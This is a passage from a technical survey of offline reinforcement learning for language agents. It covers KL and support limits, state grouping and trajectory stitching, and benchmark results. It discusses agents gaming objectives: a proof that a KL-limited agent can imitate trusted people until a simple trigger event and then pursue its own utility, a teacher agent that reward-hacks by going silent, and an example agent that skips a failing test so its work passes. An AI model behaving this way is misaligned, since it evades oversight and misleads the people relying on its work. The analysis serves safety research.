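The guarantee that Kumar and colleagues prove for the probability threshold has a related gap, because the threshold does not itself control how rare the states that permitted actions can reach are in the log. The guarantee includes an allowance for errors caused by unfamiliar states, which grows as the rarest of these reachable states becomes rarer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 and a rarest state that takes up one thousandth of the behaviour policy's time, the allowance grows by a factor of up to about 89,000. Limits on the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each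 state, address this gap directly.

### Every token has some probability

Strict support is a clear rule for a robot or a board game with a few legal moves, but it forbids nothing when it is measured against a language model. The model's final layer, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary has some probability after every history.

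Measuring support on the log itself, by contrast, restricts the learner too much. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so most full histories occur only once, and a learner limited to the one logged continuation could only copy the log.

Small probabilities also add up over a reply. If the reference model spreads a total probability of 0.1% over tens of thousands of senseless tokens at each step, a sixty-token reply has about a 6% chance of containing at least one. A learner that favours high values is even more likely to pick a senseless token if the network overvalues it. Besides training such values down, Snell and colleagues suggest lowering the model's temperature, which shifts probability towards likely tokens, or using top-p filtering. Top-p filtering keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, which turns the useless support rule into a kind of threshold.

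The designer must also choose which language model to measure against. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) uses a model pretrained on a larger body of text, on the grounds that a small log of human conversations gives a less robust estimate. This helps keep the agent's language fluent. But a limit against a general language model measures only how ordinary a reply is as text, so it can allow offers that a shop's staff might never make.

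### Tokens, messages and tool calls

A limit applied to each token and a limit applied to the whole message can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the shop's agent is considering two outputs of twenty tokens each. In the first, an apology, every token has a reference probability of 0.5. In the second, a refund call, the token that selects the refund has a reference probability of 0.02 and the other nineteen have 0.95 each.

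| Output | Probability of the whole output | Limit: every token at least 5% | Limit: whole output at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | about 1 in a million | permitted | forbidden |
| Refund call | about 0.75% | forbidden | permitted |

The apology is improbable only because there are so many ways to word one, whereas the refund call reflects a real decision, made mostly in one token. A threshold on the probability of whole messages therefore tends to penalise length and variety, while a threshold on individual tokens can miss an unusual message built from fairly common words. To limit what the agent does, the designer would have to group messages by meaning or limit the choice of tool separately from the wording.

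With a KL penalty, the total is the same whether it is computed over tokens or whole messages, because the divergence between two distributions over messages equals the expected sum of the divergences over their tokens. The difficulty is instead that the total allowance grows with the length of the message. An average allowance of 0.1 nats per token comes to 6 nats over sixty tokens. An agent could write fifty-nine of those tokens exactly as the reference model would and use all 6 nats on the one that selects a tool, which is enough to always choose a tool that the reference model would choose one time in 400. Longer written reasoning before the tool call would increase the allowance further.

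Computing requirements often determine whether a method treats tokens or whole utterances as actions. Snell and colleagues chose tokens partly because an utterance-level method has to generate candidate utterances during training, which is slow.

### The reference policy is an imitation

The developer has no formula for β, the policy of the people and programs that produced the log, so they train π₀ to predict the logged actions and measure the limit against π₀. Good imitation makes KL(β ‖ π₀) small, and the penalty makes KL(π ‖ π₀) small, where π is the policy being trained. The developer wants KL(π ‖ β) to be small, but the other two being small does not guarantee this.

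KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a new policy can be close to the imitation, and the imitation close to the staff, while the new policy is far from the staff. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a one-line example. Suppose the staff never delete a customer's account, and the imitation gives deletion a probability of 1%. The imitation is good, with KL(β ‖ π₀) about 0.01. A new policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training can amplify the flaw. If the agent is allowed a divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitation, it can delete the account half the time.

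How well the limit works therefore depends on what the imitation model predicts where it has little data. Rudner and colleagues found that these predictions can be overconfident. In their simulated robot tasks, neural networks learned from expert demonstrations and output a mean action and a variance. The variance should have grown away from the demonstrations, where the networks had no data, but it collapsed to nearly zero. Because the penalty for departing from the mean grows with the inverse of the variance, the agent was penalized heavily for departing from what was only a guess, and learning became slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, fixed the problem. Cohen and colleagues worry instead about a reference policy that is rightly unsure.

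### Weak constraint in novel situations

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that takes actions and receives observations in one long sequence. Trusted people choose the first k actions. An ideal Bayesian imitator then predicts what they would do next by considering every program that could have produced their behaviour. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start with more weight, and raises the weight of those that predict well. This is called Solomonoff induction.

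The agent maximises a utility function U, such as its total reward, while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator over the rest of its lifetime. This is stricter than a per-step limit of the same size, because the divergence at every step counts toward a single total. The limit must hold whatever the environment does.

The theorem concerns the first time that some event E happens. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy that does better than v and whose divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is less than

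d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises its argument, ξ is the probability that the imitator's model assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant. The bound does not include the trusted people's actual habits or the number of steps remaining.

For each program in the imitator's mixture that predicts the trusted people, the proof constructs a second version that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U. The second version is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the number of bits in the bound, so its starting weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ. The two versions make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weight. When E happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that now pursue U. A policy can therefore pursue U while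 differing from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

If the switch takes 200 bits, the agent incurs a one-time penalty of at most 139 nats. Averaged over 10,000 further steps, that is 0.014 nats per step, which would look negligible to anyone monitoring a per-step penalty. The agent can also imitate the trusted people exactly until a suitable event occurs, keeping its entire budget for that moment.

More data from trusted people barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but simple new ones keep occurring, if only because the step count reaches a number with a short description, such as one million. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after a great deal of driving.

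Other measures of distance have problems too. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that are optimal for U become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies the trusted people. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

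The theorem makes extreme assumptions, since it relies on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute, and on an agent that can find nearly optimal strategies. It implies a safety risk only if near-maximal utility is itself bad, as it would be if the agent could secure it only by seizing control of its own reward. A real network need not assign any probability to programs with switches in them, and might instead be overconfident, like the networks of Rudner and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, which better systems may come to resemble. The 2025 conference version still describes the formal results only as "plausibly relevant in practice".

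### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether this happens with a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

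A penalty of fixed size per token proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became irrelevant, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward.

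With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a score of about 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or force silence every time, but it used nearly all of that budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

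Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral would also predict another, so each further empty turn added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the same budget, the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The researchers advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

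When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's 82% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this type has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation model but moved more than 10 nats from the people that model imitates. Their doubt is a judgement about Mixtral's training data, not a measurement. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves one link of the theory untested. In the theory, a strategy is simple because it is optimal for a simple utility function, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The agent also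 learned by practising rather than from a log, so the result concerns the limit and not stitching.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a reference policy that underestimates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed one. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two models remain credible for the shop's staff:

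| | Refund | Replacement | Spare bulb | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The minimums add up to 0.8, so with the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks a person what to do. Disagreement between models therefore leads it to ask for help, whereas an ordinary Bayesian average would have given the spare bulb a small probability that training could amplify.

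If the true demonstrator is among the credible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

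Requests for help also become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking at each step, summed over all time, has a finite expected value. In their toy example, an imitator with about half a million possible models recommended restaurants to fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The proved bound is far looser, at roughly 10⁵⁰ for the same example if the models start with equal weight, so only the simulation shows that requests can be this rare.

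None of these papers offers a practical version for language models. The exact method is intractable, and its guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models under consideration. The designer must also guess the true demonstrator's starting weight to decide which models count as credible. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. An agent held to such a reference policy must also be allowed to stop and wait for a person.

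### After the join

Stitching leads an agent into histories where an imitation policy has the least data. In the coding log, a reference policy that conditions only on the current state gives submitting from S a probability of 88%, regardless of who skipped the test. The negative log-probability of the join is then 0.13 nats, and the limit does not flag it. A reference policy that conditions on the whole history can do better, because the log has 80 examples of agents that skipped a test themselves, and all of them handed over. If this policy estimates probabilities by adding one imaginary example of each action, it gives submitting a probability of 1 in 82, and the negative log-probability rises to 4.4 nats.

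That warning comes from the 80 examples at the join. In a longer task, the agent would continue past the join with a history that no logged session contains, so the reference policy would have to extrapolate at every later step. It might spread its probability widely, as an ideal Bayesian imitator would, and the limit would then permit too much. It might be confident and wrong, like the robot policies of Rudner and colleagues, and the limit would then hold the agent to an arbitrary guess. Or it might assign high probability to whatever the agent had recently been doing, as with the silent teacher. In each case, the limit would not reflect what the people behind the log would have done.

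The learner reaches such histories systematically, because backups direct it to the joins with the highest estimated value. Even a few places where the reference policy is too permissive can therefore matter. An imitator that asks for help should act differently there. Its models may make the same predictions on the logged histories, but no data constrains them to do so after the join, and if their predictions differ, the decision would go to a person.

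## When two conversation histories count as the same state

The join in the coding example works only if the learner treats S as the same state however the agent reached it. Language agents often use the full history as their state, which seems to prevent this. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues concatenate every token so far, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) also uses the conversation history.

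### Conversations that never meet again

Written out, a history is a list:

h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. Each step only adds to the end of the history, so if two sessions differ in their third message, their histories differ at every later step, even if the next fifty messages match word for word. The histories in a log therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

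Using the full conversation history as the state appears to rule out stitching. Stitching requires two trajectories with different beginnings to reach the same state. But a full history includes its beginning, so two trajectories that share a history began identically, and swapping their endings only reproduces trajectories already in the log. Backups still help a learner choose the best branch at each fork, but they cannot carry value from one branch to another.

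The argument assumes that the learner treats two histories as unrelated unless they are identical, but a neural network converts each history into a list of numbers, called its representation, and gives similar values to histories with similar representations. If the network represents two different histories alike, what it learns about the value of one can apply to the other, as though they were the same state. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, worked out how much data a learner needs with and without grouping histories in this way, and tested whether networks learn to group them.

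### The cost of treating every history as new

Their analysis covers pessimistic value iteration, a method based on backups that lowers its estimate for an action when the log has few examples of that action after the same history. Suppose a task takes H steps, each worth at most 1, and there are M possible histories. The log contains N examples, each consisting of a history and what happened next. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most about

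√(C · M · H³ / N) + C · M · H² / N

C measures how well the log covers good behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the best policy would take an action after some history to how often that action follows that history in the log.

The problem is M. If each step can produce k different observations, there are more than k^H histories, so the data needed grows exponentially with task length. In the word game Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a hidden five-letter word, and after each guess, colours show whether each letter is right, misplaced or absent. Each guess can produce up to 3⁵, or 243, colour patterns, so five guesses can produce up to about 850 billion sequences of patterns, without counting the guesses themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth without generalising, because a learner that meets a history absent from its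 log can only act at random.

Most of these distinctions make no difference to the game. Two players who made the same two guesses in opposite orders have different histories, but the same words remain possible for both. If the learner can sort the M histories into a much smaller number m of groups, the bound becomes

√(C · m · H³ / N) + C · m · H² / N + 2H · (ε + e)

Here ε is the greatest distance the learner allows between two histories in a group, and e is the largest error in its estimates of those distances. The exponential term is gone, but the new term does not shrink as the log grows. With thirty steps and a combined error of 0.01, the new term is 0.6, most of the maximum score in a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

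### When two histories are equivalent

The distance in this result is a bisimulation metric. Two histories are close if, under a given policy, they earn similar rewards now and lead to similar histories next:

d(h, h′) = | r(h) − r(h′) | + W( P(· | h), P(· | h′) )

In this formula, r is the expected immediate reward and P is the distribution of next histories, both under the given policy. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because d also measures the distance between those next histories, it accounts for everything up to the end of the task. The values of two histories never differ by more than the distance between them, so a learner can safely pool data from two histories at distance zero when estimating their values.

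Computing the metric d exactly requires the true rewards and the best policy, which the learner doesn't have. Hong and colleagues instead train models of the reward and the next observation, and use the policy learned so far. They then add a term to the training objective that pushes the distances between representations towards the estimated d.

### Mazes and Wordle

Hong and colleagues first tried this on a ten-by-ten grid with walls and lava. If the agent's first move is down, it trips a switch that puts the goal in a corner surrounded by lava; if its first move is right, the goal is in a safe corner. The agent cannot see the goal, so it has to remember its first move. Half of the logged trajectories were random, and most of the others headed for the dangerous goal.

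A policy trained to imitate the best quarter of the logged data also headed for the dangerous goal. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that deliberately underestimates the values of actions unlike those in the log, headed for the safe goal but often went down by mistake. With the bisimulation term, it took the correct path. The evidence consists of maps of visited squares, without success rates. Hong and colleagues think the original mistakes occurred because the network failed to retain information about its early steps, so the bisimulation term may have helped here by keeping histories distinct rather than merging them.

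The second test was to find a piece of armour in an eight-room maze in the game environment ViZDoom, using first-person images. Half of the log came from random movement and half from a policy that succeeded 60% of the time. Imitating the best 40% of trajectories gave an average score of 0.41, conservative Q-learning 0.64, and the version with the bisimulation term 0.71. When the agent always began in the farthest room, the scores were 0.12, 0.43 and 0.58. The bisimulation term's gain of 0.07 in the first setup is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.14. Its gain of 0.15 from the farthest room is more convincing, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09.

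For Wordle, they trained a transformer with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on games people posted on Twitter. Each wrong guess carried a penalty of 1. Plain imitation scored −2.83, and imitating only the best quarter of games scored −3.02. ILQL, the language version of implicit Q-learning, scored −2.21, and adding the bisimulation term raised this only slightly, to −2.19.

Hong and colleagues then measured the bisimulation loss, which the extra term is meant to reduce, during five ordinary ILQL runs. It fell steadily, even though ILQL's objective does not include it. The transformer had apparently learned which histories to treat alike by being trained to estimate values. The objection from the tree of histories is therefore much weaker, and developers cannot rely on giving the network the full history to rule out stitching, because the network may learn to ignore the parts that would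 prevent it.

Wordle is a favourable case because a short list of clues captures everything relevant in a game. A low loss is also weak evidence on its own, because a network that represented every history identically could achieve one, although it could hardly play well. Hong and colleagues describe bisimulation as sufficient but not necessary for efficient learning, and they did not check whether individual winning games combined parts of different logged games.

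### The skipped test with its history restored

In the coding log, a reference policy conditioned only on S gives submitting a probability of 600/680, or 88%. If the policy is conditioned on the full history and the agent has just skipped the test, the probability is 0/80.

The same per-step limit can therefore allow or forbid the stitched sequence, depending on how the state is defined. Strict support and a 5% threshold both permit submitting when the state is S and forbid it when the state is the full history. The result of implicit Q-learning also changes if the learner treats each full history as a separate state. The only logged action after a skip is then handing over, which is worth 0, so the expectile is 0 at any setting. Skipping is therefore worth 0 as well, and the agent attempts a repair.

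The log is overwhelming evidence that what agents do in S depends on who skipped the test. If agents submitted 88% of the time after skipping a test, the chance of seeing no submissions in eighty examples would be about one in 10⁷⁴. The examples cannot prove that agents never submit after skipping a test, because if they submitted 3.7% of the time, a log of this size would still show no submissions one time in twenty.

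A KL penalty gives less clear-cut results. Suppose the learner correctly predicts that submitting from S scores 1 even after a skip, and the history-based reference policy gives that submission the probability of 1 in 82 calculated earlier. The best policy under the penalty then skips and submits in these shares of the sessions that start in F:

| Price of divergence, λ | Reference policy sees only S | Reference policy sees the full history |
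|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 31% |

With the lowest penalty, the agent performs the sequence in almost a third of these sessions, although no logged agent did. When the state includes the full history, the penalty for joining trajectories is high, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

### Operators whose habits get crossed

The pooled probability in S is a weighted average over the histories that lead there:

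β(a | S) = sum over h in S of P(h | S) · β(a | h)

For submitting, this is (600/680) × 1 + (80/680) × 0 = 0.88, although no agent in the log behaved this way. A log produced by several operators (people or programs) mixes their habits, and a learner that groups their histories can begin a task like one operator and finish it like another.

The risk is greatest where an organisation has deliberately divided a task between people. In the online shop, junior staff might promise refunds and leave them for a supervisor, who reads the case and usually pays. If the state records only that somebody has promised a refund and nobody has paid it, an agent trained on the log can promise a refund and then pay it without a second person reading the case, because the shop's staff routinely take both actions.

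A full history helps because an operator's earlier actions show what kind of operator it is. It helps less when different operators begin the same way, or when the difference between them never appears in the text. If supervisors and junior staff share a login and write alike, the history may not show who promised the refund.

### What a grouping can safely discard

Grouping different histories into one state is often harmless. The order in which an agent read two files rarely matters, nor does whether a customer wrote "hi" or "hello". Combining different players' habits can also be harmless. If one Wordle player opens well and another finishes well, an agent that does both plays better, because the game's feedback doesn't depend on who made the guesses.

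In one history the agent skips the test itself, and in another it finds the test already skipped. Under the behaviour policy, the agent hands over in the first history and scores 0, but submits in the second and scores 1, so the bisimulation distance between them is 1. Under a policy that submits in both cases, both score 1 and the distance is 0. Hong and colleagues' theorem uses the best policy, while their practical method uses the policy being trained. As that policy learns to submit, the two histories become equivalent, provided the reward model predicts a score of 1 for submitting in the first history, even though the log contains no such submission.

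That prediction would be right, since the test suite ignores skipped tests, so the grouping works for predicting the score. But a colleague may have skipped the test for a good reason, such as the project having removed the feature it covers, whereas the trained agent skips a test that has just revealed a fault. S doesn't record who skipped the test or why, and neither fact is useful to a learner trained only to maximize the score.

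Language environments such as browsers and terminals produce text without specifying what counts as a state. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general argument that which distinctions matter depends on the goal. An agent that summarises web pages can safely merge two histories that an agent paying at a checkout must keep apart. Jeong and colleagues also argue that any grouping fine enough for every possible goal comes close to keeping the full history. A grouping learned from a proxy reward need only keep the distinctions that matter for the proxy, so it may lose some that matter for the developer's real aim.

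### Files, databases and web pages

When agents use tools, different conversations often leave the environment in the same state. Two agents can read files in different orders and still produce identical code, or run different searches and reach the same product page. A database row is the same whichever agent wrote it. The result of the next tool call usually depends on that state rather than on the conversation. Conversations with a customer are harder to group, because the customer remembers what the agent said ten messages ago.

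Several recent methods for online training use these repeated states to judge individual actions. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares the actions an agent took from the same state across several attempts at one task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, more than 65% of states recurred. Early in training, some of this repetition came from agents looping through the same states or trying invalid actions.

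He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how quickly the matches disappear when earlier states must agree as well. They used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and recorded the share of steps that had at least one match:

| Earlier states that must also match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
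| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

These figures come from groups of eight attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Logged conversations with different customers about different problems would overlap much less.

He and colleagues also found that comparing actions by current state alone gives biased estimates of how good they are. Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed, so they combined both kinds of comparison and gave more weight to longer matches. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, this raised success from 85.1% to 90.2% for an agent that remembers two earlier steps. On WebShop, the same change made the agent slightly worse, so the benefit of keeping more history varies with the task.

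*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by running Bellman backups over the shared states, so that what happened in one attempt affects the value of actions in another that did not follow the same path. In WebShop, two steps share a state if the current page is the same. In ALFWorld, the agent's location, what it is holding and the available commands must also match. Neither comparison includes the recent exchanges in the agent's prompt. In a sample from early ALFWorld training, full backups raised the share of eligible steps that drew on all eight attempts from 12.9% to 61.5%. Final success rose from 93.0% without the additional backups to 96.1% with them.

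Their method uses two definitions of state. The values depend on the coarse state, while the policy and the KL penalty depend on the full prompt. On the coding log, values of this kind would favour skipping the test, and the KL term would penalise submitting afterwards if the prompt still showed the skip. With a strict limit based on full histories instead, the agent would skip the test because S has a high estimated value, then be barred from submitting and hand over for a score of 0. To avoid this, the backups must use the same restriction on actions as the policy.

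Free text needs looser matching. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts only identical states after lightly tidying the text, to keep the groupings reproducible, whereas *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations by similarity. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that two conversations with a simulated customer almost never have identical histories. They have the agent write down what the task requires, what information is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. Two turns match if they agree on the pending action, on which details the agent already has and on the outcome of the last call. By the end of training, 48% of turns belonged to a group with turns from at least three attempts.

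This match ignores what the details are, so an agent that has noted a table for two can share a state with one that has noted a table for eight. Bao and colleagues match turns only within one task, where every attempt serves the same customer and a difference usually means that one agent misunderstood. In a log of many customers, the same rule would treat different requests as the same state.

### Summaries in place of histories

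Long sessions eventually exceed what a model can read at once, so developers shorten the history or replace it with a summary. This groups together histories that end up as the same text, even if the developer doesn't think of it as grouping. If the summary of a coding session reads "one test skipped, the rest pass", the agent is in state S, and neither it nor a reference policy reading the same summary can tell who skipped the test.

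Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for the smallest state that an agent needs. A language model wrote and revised short programs that update the state after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The agent then sees only sₜ and its instructions. For one type of ALFWorld task, the program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is holding and the phase of the task, which cuts the input from 281 to 82 tokens per step. Across ten types of task in ALFWorld and the science simulator ScienceWorld, Chittepu and colleagues found no systematic difference in success between this agent and the same agent with its full history.

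Ordinary summaries can lose information that the task score depends on. When the task was to heat an object and put it somewhere, the agent succeeded 74% of the time with its full history, 63% with summaries written by a language model, and 25% with ACON, which learns summarising guidelines from past successes and failures. When the agent had to find and move two objects, success fell from 90% with the full history to 42% with ACON. These tests used only 27 and 29 tasks, but the largest drops are too big to be explained by chance.

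These failures at least show up in the score. Chittepu and colleagues judge a state by whether the agent succeeds about as often as it did with its full history, rather than by whether it behaves the same way, because this permits smaller states. They prove that keeping behaviour close to the full-history behaviour at every step also keeps the success rate close, but the reverse does not hold. In the coding example, their criterion would accept a state that omits who skipped the test, even if the omission changed what the agent did next, as long as the test suite still passed as often.

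Summaries also make crossed habits harder to detect. He and colleagues note that their method works only if a history can be divided into separate steps, which a summary does not allow, and they suggest comparing summaries by similarity instead. A developer who keeps the original histories can check more directly by splitting each group by what came before and comparing how often each action followed.

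## Evidence of stitching in language agents

Whether a language agent joins parts of different sessions depends on which histories its network treats as similar, and only experiments can show how often that happens. The early experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used versions of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. Later ones use models with seven to nine billion parameters, and one trains an agent to operate a phone. Most of them build on implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), Snell and colleagues' adaptation of implicit Q-learning to text.

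### How ILQL turns values into words

ILQL starts from three copies of a pretrained language model. The first learns to imitate the agent's side of the logged conversations and becomes the reference policy π₀. The second learns values. The third is updated slowly toward the second and supplies estimates for the training targets, so that the targets don't change sharply with every update.

The second copy has extra output layers, called value heads, whose input is the model's internal representation after each token. Two of them estimate Q(h, a), giving one number for every token a that the agent could write after the history h. ILQL uses the lower of the two estimates when it computes targets, to guard against overestimation. The third head estimates V(h), the value of the history.

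For every token the agent wrote in the log, training minimises the sum of three losses. The first two come from implicit Q-learning. One is a squared error that moves Q(h, a) towards r + γ · V(h′), where h′ is the next history, and the other is the expectile loss that fits V(h) to Q(h, a). In the middle of a message, h′ is h with one more token. After the token that ends the message, h′ also includes the other speaker's reply, and any reward arrives then. A good outcome therefore raises the value estimates token by token, from the end of a message back to its start, and then through the messages before it.

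The third loss is

−α · log [ exp Q(h, a) / sum over a′ of exp Q(h, a′) ]

It raises the value of the logged token relative to all others, with a weight α that ranged from 0.0001 for Wordle to 1 for dialogue.

When the agent runs, ILQL multiplies the reference probability of each possible next token by implicit Q-learning's weight, exp[(Q − V)/λ], where Q − V is called the advantage, and rescales the results to add up to 1. V is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels out. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% and Q-values of 0.6 and 0.9. If 1/λ is 8, one of the settings that Snell and colleagues tried, the second token's probability rises from 20% to 73%.

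The one-step baseline in these experiments is ILQL with τ set to 0.5, which makes V the average over logged actions. It still uses backups, so it can carry value from one session to another, as one-step learners with backups could in the coding example. Comparing it with ILQL therefore shows whether favouring the best continuations helps, but not whether joining sessions helps.

### A Wordle log that defeats one-step improvement

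To test for repeated improvement, Snell and colleagues mixed Wordle games from three artificial players. A strong player, which always chose the most informative word, supplied 9% of the games. A deliberately bad player supplied 45.5%. It made the same first two guesses as the strong player, then only repeated those words. The rest came from a mediocre player, which guessed at random half the time and otherwise picked a random word that fitted the clues.

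Only about one in six games with the strong opening continued well, so its average result was worse than that of the mediocre player's opening, even though it is the best start for a player who continues well. The one-step learner therefore preferred the mediocre opening, while ILQL more often gave the strong one the higher value. The test compares learned values and does not measure how well either method plays.

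This is good evidence that repeated improvement can work in a transformer that reads full histories. It isn't evidence of stitching, because the log contains the strong player's complete games. The strong player and the saboteur also begin identically, so the learner only has to pick the better branch where their games diverge and never has to connect two games with different beginnings.

Snell and colleagues also used 214,930 human games from Twitter. The tweets showed only the coloured squares, so the researchers filled in words from a list of 200 that would produce the same colours. Each wrong guess lost one point. Plain imitation scored −2.61, filtered imitation −2.38, one-step improvement −2.23 and ILQL −2.13, while the strong artificial player scored −1.75. One-step improvement closed 44% of the gap between plain imitation and that player, and ILQL closed 56%.

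### Questions about a hidden picture

In the Visual Dialogue task, the agent asks questions about a picture it cannot see, and another model answers. The agent loses a point every turn until the conversation narrows down the picture well enough. Snell and colleagues added a second version of the reward that subtracts two more points when the answer is just "yes" or "no". A third version extends this penalty to many other uninformative answers, such as those containing "maybe" or "can't".

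| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard reward the methods barely differ, because the people in the log already asked nearly the best questions for it. With the penalties, learning values helps a great deal, but one-step improvement achieves most of ILQL's gain over plain imitation, 94% with the yes/no penalty and 88% with the wider one. ILQL's lead of 0.34 with the yes/no penalty is weak evidence that further rounds help, since the two scores have uncertainties of 0.13 and 0.14. Snell and colleagues also reported the best of twelve settings for ILQL but the best of three for the baseline. The lead of 1.06 with the wider penalty is harder to explain by chance.

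Even a real lead might not come from stitching. The penalty immediately follows the question that caused it, so an agent can avoid most of it by choosing each question better. ILQL also had a large lead in an experiment with Reddit comments, where each task was a single reply, so there was no later conversation to stitch. Trained on real upvotes, it scored 9.83 out of 10, against 6.23 for one-step improvement. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic tasks it is harder to tell what structure in the data makes ILQL's gains possible.

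### Eight tasks with and without backups

LMRL Gym (Abdulhai et al.) provides a better comparison for stitching, between ILQL and Monte Carlo value learning. Both methods train a value head, but Monte Carlo learning trains it without backups, on the total reward that followed in the same session.

The benchmark has eight tasks, each with a log for training and a simulator for testing. Five are games: a maze, a text adventure called Text-Nav, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. For these, the researchers used programs to generate near-optimal play, then mixed in bad moves or play from weaker players. The other three tasks are conversations. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the agent must identify an object or a city, and in Car Dealer it negotiates a sale. For the first two, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations, and a pair of GPT-2 models trained on them produced the 100,000 in each log.

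All the trained agents were versions of GPT-2. In the scores below, 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the log's average and 100 is the best possible result. The maze and Text-Nav each have a version that hides the agent's location.

| Task | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, location hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| Text-Nav | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
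| Text-Nav, location hidden | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
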